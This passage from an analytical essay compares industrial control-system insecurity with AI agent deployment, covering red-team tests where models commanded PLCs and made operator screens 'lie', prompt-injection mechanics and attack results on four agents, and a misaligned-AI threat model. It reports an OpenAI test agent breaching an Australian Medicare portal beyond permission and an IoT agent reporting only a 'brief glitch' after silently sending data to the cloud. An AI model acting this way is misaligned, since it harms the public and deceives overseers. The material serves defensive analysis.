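The models also recovered from mistakes. One tried to change what the operators' screens displayed, but edited the wrong version and saw no effect. It then found the version in use and took over the screens. It also found that a single SCADA gateway was already logged in to 14 devices, including every PLC it had found, so access to the gateway gave it access to all of them. The model noted that it could send commands to the controllers and make the screens "lie" at the same time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* stresses that the model inferred this. The test didn't show that false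 readings would deceive a real operator.

Firewalls, separate network zones and endpoint protection slowed the models down or blocked particular actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting that allowed only local control kept a model from starting a motor remotely. In several cases, the models then found another way.

There are several reasons for caution. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment and didn't name the models, and nobody has independently repeated the test. It also sells a line of security products that, according to Help Net Security's *Booz Allen's Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026), "fight AI with AI." The person approving each step may have caught errors that would otherwise have ruined the run. Most importantly, moving a robotic arm under control doesn't show that a model could break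 something. The test is good evidence that models can find and command equipment, but only weak evidence that they know which commands do damage. The strongest sign that they might is the mapping of the arm's protected zones, because an attacker would need that information to get around them.

The models at Booz Allen mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own protocols. Results are less impressive where the attacker has to defeat a controller's software. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes how Forescout had a researcher work with Claude to adapt an existing attack from one PLC model to another by the same manufacturer. It took eight and a half hours and cost $536 in AI usage. That is a low price for expert work, but it still required an expert, because Claude followed false leads and the researcher had to steer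 it toward the relevant part of the code. Forescout used Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken it and may already need less help.

Frenos, another security company, came closer to testing whether models know what would do damage. It had ten models write 2,520 plans for attacking water and power systems and found that the three best commercial models produced a workable plan about 90% of the time. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so 36.2% of the time or less. That gap helps defenders while it lasts, because a company can cut off a customer who misuses its model but can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. However, Frenos gave the models the information they needed. Some of the plans might well fail at a real plant because, as Frenos admits, they left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have.

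Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than the work would usually take. The aim is to reconstruct a reported attack quickly, test it against a plant's defenses and update them if it gets through (PNNL, 2026). Independent measurements may come from Stormbreaker, a testbed the US government announced in July 2026 for evaluating AI models in power and industrial systems (U.S. Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026).

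### Old automation and basic defenses

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks much of this alarm is marketing. His MalwareTech blog essay *Machine Speed is a lie* points out that fast automatic attacks are decades old. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet within a day, and in 2003 SQL Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. AI models are slow by comparison. He adds that most criminals don't bother with AI because they can buy good tools from other criminals, and that the supposed first AI-powered ransomware turned out to be a university project.

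Human intruders are also fast. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that in 2025 intruders took 29 minutes on average to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. The 16 minutes at Booz Allen measures something different, but that speed is not obviously beyond what people can do.

SQL Slammer's speed is a good answer to the claim that AI makes attacks uniquely fast, but a weaker answer to the claim that AI supplies know-how. The worm could spread so quickly because it did the same thing on every machine. The models at Monterrey and Booz Allen identified what unfamiliar equipment was for and changed their approach when something failed. Worms can't do this work, which in industrial attacks has needed people with time and training.

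Hutchins's evidence that AI attackers are weak also quickly became outdated. It comes from a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test in which Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. Hutchins estimated the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success and remarked that an attacker could hire several people for that. In December 2026, AISI published results for a much better protected network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

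The two tests had different networks and goals, so the prices aren't strictly comparable, but people would no longer be cheaper. AISI lists many caveats, including that it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The simulated office network had no industrial equipment, so the result applies to reaching the plant, not to what happens there.

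One of those caveats supports Hutchins's argument. He recommends Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps stored passwords and similar secrets out of an intruder's reach, but AISI had turned it off because it didn't work well with the simulation. So the result doesn't show that models can defeat the defenses he recommends. At Monterrey, an ordinary password that nobody could guess was enough to stop the attack.

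However, not every site has good basic security. The Polish sites still had default passwords ten years after the first attack on Ukraine's grid, and many small utilities have nobody responsible for changing them. Until now, such a utility could count on most intruders not recognizing its control system or not knowing what to do with it. It can count on that less as AI models improve, but removing the connection works whoever or whatever is looking for it. After the July attack, Braham disconnected its system from all public-facing networks.

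## AI systems as newly connected software

Companies are connecting AI much as they once connected controllers and cameras. The connection saves labor and takes little expertise, and whoever sets it up often assumes that no stranger will find it. Braham could take its water system off public networks because its pumps run without them, but disconnecting an AI agent is seldom an option because it is of little use without access to its user's email, files or accounts.

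Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, compare AI agents to the early internet, which engineers designed without built-in security. They argue that each new capability enlarges an agent's attack surface. Memory, for example, lets an agent learn from earlier work, but an attacker who plants a false record in it can influence what the agent does weeks later. They want developers to design safeguards along with capabilities, but much of the AI software now on the internet falls short of that.

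### Exposed AI tools

Censys counted 164,088 internet addresses with exposed AI tools in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, according to Help Net Security. An earlier preview from Censys gave higher totals, about 183,000 and 294,000, but almost the same growth. There are now about twice as many exposed AI tools as exposed industrial hosts, and their number is rising much faster. AI tools increased by 63% in nine months, while industrial hosts increased by 4% in about thirty months. As yearly rates:

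AI tools: 1.63^(12/9) ≈ 1.92, or 92% a year

industrial hosts: 1.04^(12/30) ≈ 1.016, or 1.6% a year

The most common of the 44 products in the count is n8n, with nearly 114,000 addresses. It automates office work by linking AI to other services. When an invoice arrives by email, for example, n8n can have a model read the amount and then enter it in the accounts. To do this, it stores the passwords for both the mailbox and the accounts. About 77,000 of the n8n servers run a version with at least one critical vulnerability. Sabin (2026) points out in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that Censys hasn't established that attackers could exploit them.

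OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, spread even faster. Its first release with a control panel, a web page for managing the agent, came out on January 5, 2026. Six days later Censys found two exposed panels, and by April 7 there were 85,478. That is slightly more than the number of industrial devices that Shodan listed in May 2021, some forty years after Modbus was introduced. Sabin gives a later figure of about 54,000. Some owners may have secured their panels and others lost interest in the agent.

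An exposed panel isn't necessarily open to strangers. In Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), an early count from January, most panels required a token, which works like a password. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) cites a Mysterium VPN study that found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of which had an HTTP login. That figure may not count services protected in other ways, such as by requiring a token on their own page.

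AI tools should be easier to fix than controllers, because installing an update doesn't usually mean stopping a factory, but owners may still not install it. Censys tracked four ordinary business programs from January 2024 to May 2026 and found that the share of servers running the oldest versions hardly changed, probably because people had abandoned those servers. Owners of Cleo MFT, a file-transfer program, typically updated about 1.9% of their servers a month until criminals attacked it. By January 2025, 63% of the servers that Censys saw again had a newer version. Some utilities similarly wait for the first attack before paying for security.

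### One gateway, many keys

Some of the riskiest AI tools are among the fastest growing. The number of exposed copies of Langflow, a tool for building agents, rose by 169% in the nine months to July 2026. Langflow has had 18 published vulnerabilities since 2024, and attackers have exploited four of them. Some let a stranger run programs on the server without logging in. Exposed copies of LiteLLM nearly doubled over the same period, and attackers are exploiting a flaw in it that also requires no login.

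LiteLLM is a gateway, a hub for connecting to commercial models (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Suppose a company uses models from five providers. Each provider issues an API key, a long password that a program sends with its requests. The company could copy all five keys into every application, but it is simpler to store them in LiteLLM, which forwards each request to the right provider. That also leaves fewer copies of the keys to protect, though an intruder who breaks into the gateway gets all five.

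Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise* reports that TrendAI, a security business, found more than 23,000 exposed LiteLLM gateways. Over 3,000 of them could also give agents access to tools. In some deployments, the tools ran under the same cloud account as the gateway, so an intruder who exploited a flaw in the gateway could reach the company's databases and other cloud services as well as the gateway's keys.

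An intruder who takes over the pump's PLC can operate only the equipment connected to it, but the reach of an AI gateway depends on the permissions its owner has granted, which can extend across the whole company. A closer industrial parallel is the SCADA gateway in Booz Allen's test, which was already logged in to 14 devices. In the formula for expected harm, connecting AI this way raises both N and h, the harm per successful attack. Recovery is easier, though, because a company can cancel a stolen key within minutes of noticing the theft, whereas the Israeli food producer spent most of a week repairing its refrigeration.

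Keys can also leak from the companies that process a customer's requests. From July to November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million test prompts to AI providers, with fake passwords and keys hidden in them. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use these, so any attempt to use one showed that someone had seen the prompt. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes evidence of leaks at three or more providers. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys for Amazon's cloud service, tested some within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests. The thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the providers handled them alongside the test prompts.

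### A new protocol with an old assumption

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server gives the model a list of tools to choose from, such as one that searches a database or sends an email. The protocol doesn't require the server to verify who sent a request. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) explains that developers generally intend these servers to run on a single computer or inside a trusted network, which is similar to the assumption Modicon's engineers made in 1979, when it was much easier to justify.

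Censys began scanning for MCP servers on April 24, 2026. Four days later it had found 12,520 on the public internet, and by May 6 the total was over 21,000, though much of that increase may be servers the scan had not yet reached. Of the first 12,520, 11,379 listed at least one tool. Judging by the tools' names, 1,056 servers gave access to databases and 687 allowed control of a computer. Only 74 involved smart homes or other connected devices, so few of these tools give direct access to physical equipment.

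Censys read the lists of tools but didn't try the tools, so some servers might have refused an actual request. At least one of the most alarming servers was probably a decoy.

Nearly 90% of the servers used a version of MCP that supports a standard way to check permissions but doesn't enforce it. The owners of these servers aren't limited by equipment from the 1980s. They resemble the buyers of new industrial systems who, according to Peterson, could choose a secure protocol but almost never do.

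### Instructions hidden in text

A login would keep strangers from using an MCP server directly. It wouldn't stop prompt injection, because the attacker's text reaches the agent in the course of its ordinary work. Suppose the town's water utility has an agent that reads email and keeps the maintenance calendar, and a clerk asks it to summarize the morning's mail. An agent of the common type that Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe would work roughly like this:

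1. The agent's software combines its standing instructions with the clerk's request and sends the text to the model.
2. The model's reply calls for a tool, in this case the one that opens the mailbox.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the emails to the same text.
4. The model processes the longer text and produces the next step, until the task is finished.

One of the emails, from a stranger, contains a sentence telling the agent to cancel next week's pump inspection. By step 4 that sentence is in the same text as the clerk's request. Current models can't reliably separate instructions from the material they are supposed to work on, so the agent may cancel the inspection.

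A PLC that accepts Modbus commands cannot verify that a stop command came from the control room, just as the model cannot reliably verify that an instruction came from the clerk.

The PLC's weakness has a known fix, even if few plants use it. A newer protocol can require a digital signature on every command, so the PLC rejects any command without a valid one. The utility loses nothing, because a pump controller never needs commands from strangers. But an agent that handles email has to read what strangers write. A signature could prove that a supplier sent an email, but not that its contents are harmless, since the supplier may have forwarded somebody else's text.

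Ordinary computers once had a related problem. They keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers could get them to run data as a program. Designers responded by marking areas of memory whose contents the computer must never run. Pirch and colleagues say nobody has found a widely accepted equivalent for language models.

Models do have one advantage over a PLC, which carries out every valid command. They sometimes ignore or refuse a planted instruction. But an attacker can send another email at almost no cost. If each had a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 emails works would be:

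1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend treating the model as an untrusted user and having the software around it enforce limits. The utility's agent could have permission to add inspections to the calendar but not to cancel them. But each limit makes the agent a little less useful. The agent could ask the clerk to approve cancellations instead, although people who get many such requests tend to approve them without much thought.

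### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues also tested how well current agents enforce such limits. They tried 16 attacks on each of four open-source agents with different designs. Eleven came from someone who could send the agent messages, and five came through a malicious skill, an add-on written by a third party. The aims included reading another user's conversations, stealing passwords and altering the agent's own program.

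Each agent ran on a simulated computer that the researchers reset before every test. A separate monitor recorded what happened on that computer, so the results didn't depend on the agent's account of its actions. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | many features, easy to use | 16 | 0 | 0 |
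| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted environment | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | rebuilt with security as the priority | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | deliberately small and simple | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The same number of attacks succeeded against IronClaw and Nanobot, but IronClaw benefited from having fewer features to attack. Of the attacks that applied, 7 of 12 worked on IronClaw and 7 of 15 on Nanobot. Leaving out features is a legitimate way to reduce the attack surface, and Howard and colleagues would have counted it in IronClaw's favor.

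Sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the computer, helped the most. The five attacks that tested it directly all worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. One worked on IronClaw and one on NemoClaw. None worked on Nanobot, but the researchers had turned on its sandbox, which is off by default. Two other attacks worked on all four agents. One extracted another user's conversations, and the other made the agent send messages to people it had no reason to contact.

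The researchers used one open-weight model for the main tests and repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the attacks still worked, though some needed rewording. The researchers conclude that the weaknesses are mainly in the software around the model, which is fairly good news because many of them have known remedies. The four projects were between two and six months old when they were tested in May 2026, so their scores may change quickly.

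### Agents that switch real devices

Agents can also inherit weaknesses from the equipment they control. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined three agents that jointly ran a home with real lights, switches, motion sensors and a camera. The agents coordinated over MQTT, a simple protocol common in household devices. Each device or agent sends its messages to a central program called a broker, which passes them on.

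The broker accepted all four commands the researchers sent it: one without a sender, one with a false sender, a copy of an old command, and one sent straight to a safety-related channel. An attacker would first need some access to the home's private network. The study left out prompt injection, so the weakness it found is the same as in Modbus, which does not authenticate commands, even though this system runs on some of the latest AI models. The researchers expect remedies that industrial engineers already have, such as signed messages, to work here too.

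After the tests, the forged messages led the agent in charge to treat all MQTT messages as suspect and refuse genuine commands from its operator, an effect they couldn't have had on a PLC. The operator had to resolve the problem over Telegram, a messaging app. An attacker could therefore lock owners out of their own system just by sending obvious fakes.

The researchers also gave one agent more sensor data than its local model could handle. The software silently passed the work to a cloud provider, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch." An owner who believed the data stayed in the house would have been wrong, like a utility that doesn't know about a contractor's modem.

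Zhan and colleagues measured an average of 117 milliseconds between an agent sending a command and the system confirming the change. They infer that an automatic monitor could stop a malicious command to a door lock, which takes about 500 milliseconds to move. That is plausible, but they timed commands to lights and didn't build the monitor. When they cut the Wi-Fi connection of an agent running on a phone, nobody could reach or monitor it for about 36 seconds. The gap would probably be shorter with a more typical backup connection.

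The paper concludes that how people deploy agents affects security more than which model they choose or how they word its instructions. Its experiments can't establish this because they didn't include attacks on the model.

### One server and 7,000 vacuums

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuums made by the Chinese company DJI. He had bought a DJI Romo and wanted to steer it with a PlayStation controller. According to Fortune (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved the vacuum was his. The servers accepted the same token for other people's vacuums in 24 countries, so he could view live video from strangers' homes, switch on microphones and see floor plans.

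Azdoufal reported the flaw to The Verge, a technology news site, instead of exploiting it. According to The Verge's explanation, as relayed in Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026), the vacuums used the MQTT messaging protocol, and DJI's broker checked whether a token was valid but not which vacuums it covered. Sims's *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* (2026) reports that the same servers also controlled several thousand portable power stations, bringing the total to over 10,000 devices.

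Mirai's operators had to find and infect each camera separately. A single mistake on DJI's servers gave access to thousands of devices at once, and a search for exposed vacuums would have missed it. The flaw did not involve AI in the vacuums, but a company that runs AI agents for thousands of customers is in a similar position, and its agents may also hold the customers' passwords.

The same arrangement let DJI fix every vacuum centrally. DJI says it found the flaw in late January and distributed fixes automatically on February 8 and 10, according to Dagens' *They paid $2,000 — then their robot vacuum could spy on them*. The first fix didn't take effect everywhere, and The Verge knew of at least one other vulnerability. Still, DJI's response of about two weeks was very fast compared with the response for the cameras Mirai infected, many of which had no automatic updates.

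Hosted AI models share this advantage. When a provider retrains a model or adds a filter, it can update all its customers at once, whereas a utility might wait decades to replace a controller. But a model provider can't update the n8n servers and LiteLLM gateways that customers run themselves, which store many of the keys, or change models that people have already downloaded. And it can only reduce prompt injection, since nobody yet knows how to eliminate it.

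Relying on one provider also makes failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 companies each run their own agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. About ten companies will have one, probably at different times. If all 1,000 depend on one service with a 1% chance of failing, the average is the same:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year all 1,000 companies fail at once. That is worse than ten separate failures a year if the companies would normally help one another, as neighboring water utilities do.

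### AI in the control room

In December 2025, CISA and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise plant owners who want to use AI to understand the risks and check whether existing technology would do the job just as well. Owners who still want AI should test it away from live equipment first, decide who is responsible for it and keep people in charge of safety.

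The guidance distinguishes predictive models from language models. Plants have used predictive models for years, for instance to spot a generator likely to fail within a month. These models typically run close to the equipment, at levels 0 to 3 of the Purdue model, while language models typically do office work at levels 4 and 5. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false information.

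The agencies' most useful advice for limiting an attack is to have the plant send data out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An agent that calculates the cheapest hours for pumping could receive readings from the water tower and send suggestions to an operator, who would change the set point. A prompt injection could still produce a bad suggestion, but it couldn't start the pump. Where AI controls equipment directly, they want safety limits, points at which a person can intervene, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

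The advice is voluntary, and it is unclear how many plants follow it or even use AI. In the 2026 SANS survey, at least a quarter of AI deployments in industrial operations could write to control systems. That suggests many plants have gone further than the agencies recommend. But the survey question covers a wide range of uses, from adding a repair to a maintenance list to starting a pump, which is much riskier.

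Sometimes the vendor decides to add AI. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. Owners should ask whether the device can run without one and insist on being able to turn the AI off. A utility that doesn't ask could end up with another unrecorded connection, like the modems contractors installed.

The agencies also worry that staff who rely on AI will forget how to run the equipment without it. This could happen without any attack, and it would weaken the manual fallback that limited the damage in Ukraine and Minnesota. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against separate sensors and their own senses. According to Langner, experienced staff at Natanz could have heard the centrifuges changing speed while the screens showed nothing wrong.

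## Does the precedent carry over to misaligned AI?

People who wanted something were behind Stuxnet, Mirai and the attacks on power and water systems. A misaligned AI would be a different kind of attacker, because nobody would have told it to attack anything. The history of connected machines may still help to predict how much harm it could do. The argument runs like this:

1. When a technology is more useful connected, people connect it before they secure it.
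2. Its weaknesses last for years after engineers know about them.
3. Companies are deploying AI under the same incentives.
4. AI's connections reach systems whose misuse does serious harm.
5. A misaligned AI could use those connections, and would.

Wide deployment therefore lowers the capability a misaligned AI needs to cause a catastrophe. An AI with no connections would need great skill to persuade people to give it access or hack into every system it needed, while one that already handled thousands of companies' mail, payments and machinery could use the access it had.

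As stated, the argument needs all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true would be only about a third:

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

The real premises aren't independent, because similar incentives lie behind the first three. With the same 80% figures, the chance that all the premises hold would therefore be somewhat higher, but each one still needs checking separately.

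### Whether the cases were picked for failure

Cameras, pump controllers and television boxes are well-known examples because their security failed. Looking only at such cases will suggest that people always connect systems first and secure them later. A fairer test would also include technologies whose failure has serious consequences and matters to someone powerful.

Card payments pass only part of this test. Shops connected their card terminals to banks decades ago, when cards had magnetic stripes that criminals could easily copy, and the stripes stayed in use long after this weakness was well known. But the fraud never became bad enough to stop people using cards, and the companies involved could make each other pay for the losses. Many American shops bought chip terminals only around October 2015, when the card networks began charging counterfeit fraud to whichever side, bank or shop,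 hadn't adopted chips. As in Anderson's cash machine example, the lesson is that security improves when whoever can provide it also pays for the losses from not having it.

Regulators must certify a new model of aircraft, including its electronics, before airlines can fly passengers in it. Even so, aircraft now broadcast their positions over ADS-B, a system that, like Modbus, can't verify who sent a signal. Nuclear plants also have a mixed record. In January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection and disabled a safety display for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and the staff had an analog backup. US regulators adopted a rule on protecting nuclear plants' computer systems in 2009.

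The premise is too strong. People tend to connect first and secure later unless a regulator can stop them or they have to pay for the harm themselves, and even then they sometimes do it. This narrower claim still covers most AI agents. The seven countries' advice on AI in control rooms is voluntary, and almost nine in ten of the MCP servers that Censys found used a version of the protocol that doesn't enforce permission checks. The claim may not cover an agent at a bank or in an aircraft, where existing rules also apply to AI.

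### Central updates and machine-checked proofs

Pumps and cameras may be a poor guide to how long AI's weaknesses will last. Phones and web browsers are just as connected, and their makers release fixes that most users install within weeks, often without noticing. A hosted AI model is more like a browser than a pump controller. The browser comparison doesn't hold for gateways that customers run themselves or models that people have downloaded. No update has yet eliminated prompt injection.

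AI may also help defenders remove old weaknesses. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, ready-made components that many programs share. A normal test runs a program on many inputs and looks for crashes, while a proof covers every input up to a set size. Experts have written proofs about software by hand for decades, but the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the standard defenses are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs.

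RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, then checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the corrected version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of testing had missed it. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

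Other companies are doing similar work, including Google DeepMind, which used AI agents to prove that the encryption code in the messaging app Signal does what its specification requires. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* that the agents flagged only 1% of the code for people to review.

These results are impressive, but a proof covers only what somebody has specified. The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a model of the Linux operating system. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz points out that someone has to write down how a program should behave before an AI can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything.

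An experiment at Anthropic suggests how much depends on this step. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs containing 21 known logic bugs, cases where the software breaks a rule it should follow. Working from the source code alone, the model found 11 of them when it reviewed the code and eight when it tried to write informal proofs. When the researchers also told it which rule to check, it found 20 by review and 21 by proof. The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 needed less help, finding 15 without being told the rule.

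The town's pump controller is insecure by design, so a proof could establish that it works exactly as designed without making the town any safer. An AI could write a specification that requires signed commands, and perhaps software to implement it, but an old controller may be unable to run that software.

Even in maintained software, someone still has to fix a bug after it is found. The runs in Anthropic's experiment turned up 316 other bugs in the old versions. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, which leaves 127 to deal with. On MalwareTech, Hutchins makes a related point about intrusions. If a company needs 30 minutes to shut an intruder out and the average intruder needs 29 to move on, instant detection by an AI won't let the company stop that intruder in time.

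The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organizations wrote in an open letter that defenders have a "limited window", perhaps only months, to use AI to fix weaknesses, as CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports. That may be enough time for a browser maker, but it is far too short for utilities whose controllers stay in service for 20 to 30 years. Maintained software will probably become much safer while neglected equipment stays as it is, widening the gap between them.

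### Who pays when an agent does harm

A camera's owner loses almost nothing when the camera attacks a stranger's website, but a company has a serious problem when its agent deletes its customer records. This difference should make companies more careful with agents than households were with cameras, and it is a good reason not to treat Mirai as the model for everything that follows.

It may not make them careful enough. Utilities also bear most of the harm when they lose control of their pumps, yet many neglected their pumps because attacks were rare. In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents*, Dave Gerry, who runs the security company Bugcrowd, says people have given agents "the crown jewels" to make their lives easier. He adds that tools companies approved years ago have since gained AI features, so a company may have agents it never decided to use. Bugcrowd profits from such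 worries, but utilities ended up with modems they didn't know about in the same way.

The objection is weaker when an agent harms somebody outside the company. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The portal held totals and averages rather than patient records, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen personal information.

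OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. It told the Australian agency responsible on September 10, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff read the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

Most of the cost of investigating and repairing this fell on Australia. Whether OpenAI pays depends on the law. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government task force is considering whether the company committed an offense. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who studies existential risk at Cambridge. He thinks governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before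 writing new ones for AI.

Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm:

expected harm to everyone = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

the company's expected loss = 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

A company that looked only at its own losses would spend at most $10 million to prevent a problem that is worth $1 billion to prevent. Its managers may well care about more than those losses. Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI has publicly said the industry can't responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. So the incentives around AI are better than they were for cameras when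 the harms are small, frequent and fall on the company itself, but no better when the harms are rare, enormous and fall on other people.

### What a connection is worth to an attacker

The most reassuring part of the industrial precedent is how rarely access has led to damage. Strangers could reach about 134,000 industrial hosts, but Waterfall counted only 57 attacks with physical effects in 2025. Most AI connections lead to even less dangerous systems. For example, few of the MCP servers that Censys found control physical devices. In the Medicare breach, too, the agent got in but did little harm.

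The reply is that access has been harmless for reasons that may change. The formula for expected harm can show how much this matters. Leaving out h, the harm per success, gives the number of damaging successes to expect if somebody tries every system:

expected successes = N × w × k

The base case uses Censys's 134,000 hosts as N. It assumes that a tenth of them are weak and that an intruder who gets into a weak host does damage one time in a thousand. The table shows this case and three variations. The values of w and k are invented.

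| N (reachable) | w (share that is weak) | k (chance of damage) | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 13 |
| 134,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 268 |
| 67,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 134 |
| 6,700 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 13 |

If AI raises k from 0.001 to 0.02, the expected number of successes rises from 13 to 268. Taking half the hosts off the internet would cut that to 134, which is still ten times the original number. To get back to 13, owners would have to disconnect 95% of the hosts. The number of exposed Rockwell controllers fell 47% in six years. If the number of hosts fell 47% every six years, a 95% reduction would take about 30 years.

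A twentyfold increase in k is large but not absurd. If AI helps with both finding the equipment and choosing a damaging command, the chance of success at each step has to rise only by a factor of about four and a half. The starting value of k is harder to defend. If all 57 physical attacks of 2025 had come through the 13,400 weak hosts, that would be about 0.4% of the hosts in a year. But some of the attacks surely came by other routes, and most of the hosts probably never faced a serious attempt, so this figure alone is weak evidence about k.

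The example also assumes that an attacker tries all 13,400 weak hosts, and it counts successes rather than harm. Damage to 268 pump stations scattered over several countries and months would be expensive and annoying, but damage to 268 sites on one power grid during a cold night could kill people. The product is the same in both cases because it ignores timing, geography and how important the weak sites are. It also ignores how owners respond to the first few attacks. Braham took its system off public networks at once, and a wave of damage would presumably persuade others to do the same.

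Finally, N covers only equipment on the public internet. It would not have included the second Polish heat and power plant, and it leaves out every system where an AI agent already has permission to act.

### An attacker that already has the keys

Stuxnet's developers, Mirai's operators and the intruders in Poland all started as outsiders and had to find a way in. Most of the defenses in this history aim to keep intruders out, but a deployed AI agent starts with an account, a password and assigned tasks. The history may therefore understate the risk from a misaligned AI, or it may be the wrong comparison altogether.

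The formula gives some idea of how much it could understate the risk. Earlier, k was the product of r, the chance of reaching the equipment and getting it to accept commands, d, the chance of choosing damaging ones, and s, the chance that the safeguards fail. With the same invented values, and a tenth of the systems weak, an outsider's chance per reachable system is:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0005

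An agent with permission to operate a system doesn't need it to be weak and has already reached it, so w and r are both 1:

1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025

That is 50 times as high. But agents may have permission to operate far fewer systems than strangers can reach, and nobody has a good count. The SANS survey measured only the share of AI deployments that could write to control systems, not the number of plants involved.

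Employees and contractors may be a better comparison than hackers. Organizations have long trusted people who could rob or ruin them. They split important tasks between two people, limit what each person can do, and keep and check records. All of this can work for AI agents, and some of it works better, since software can log everything an agent does and cut off its access in a second. However, employees also fear prison and dismissal. They also differ from one another, so 1,000 employees are very unlikely to all be dishonest, while 1,000 copies of one model could easily share the same fault.

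This comparison also weakens the link to industrial history. An agent that can already start the pump doesn't need an unpatched flaw or a default password, so late fixes and long-lasting weaknesses matter less. The record of pumps and cameras is therefore least informative about the kind of attacker that may be most dangerous.

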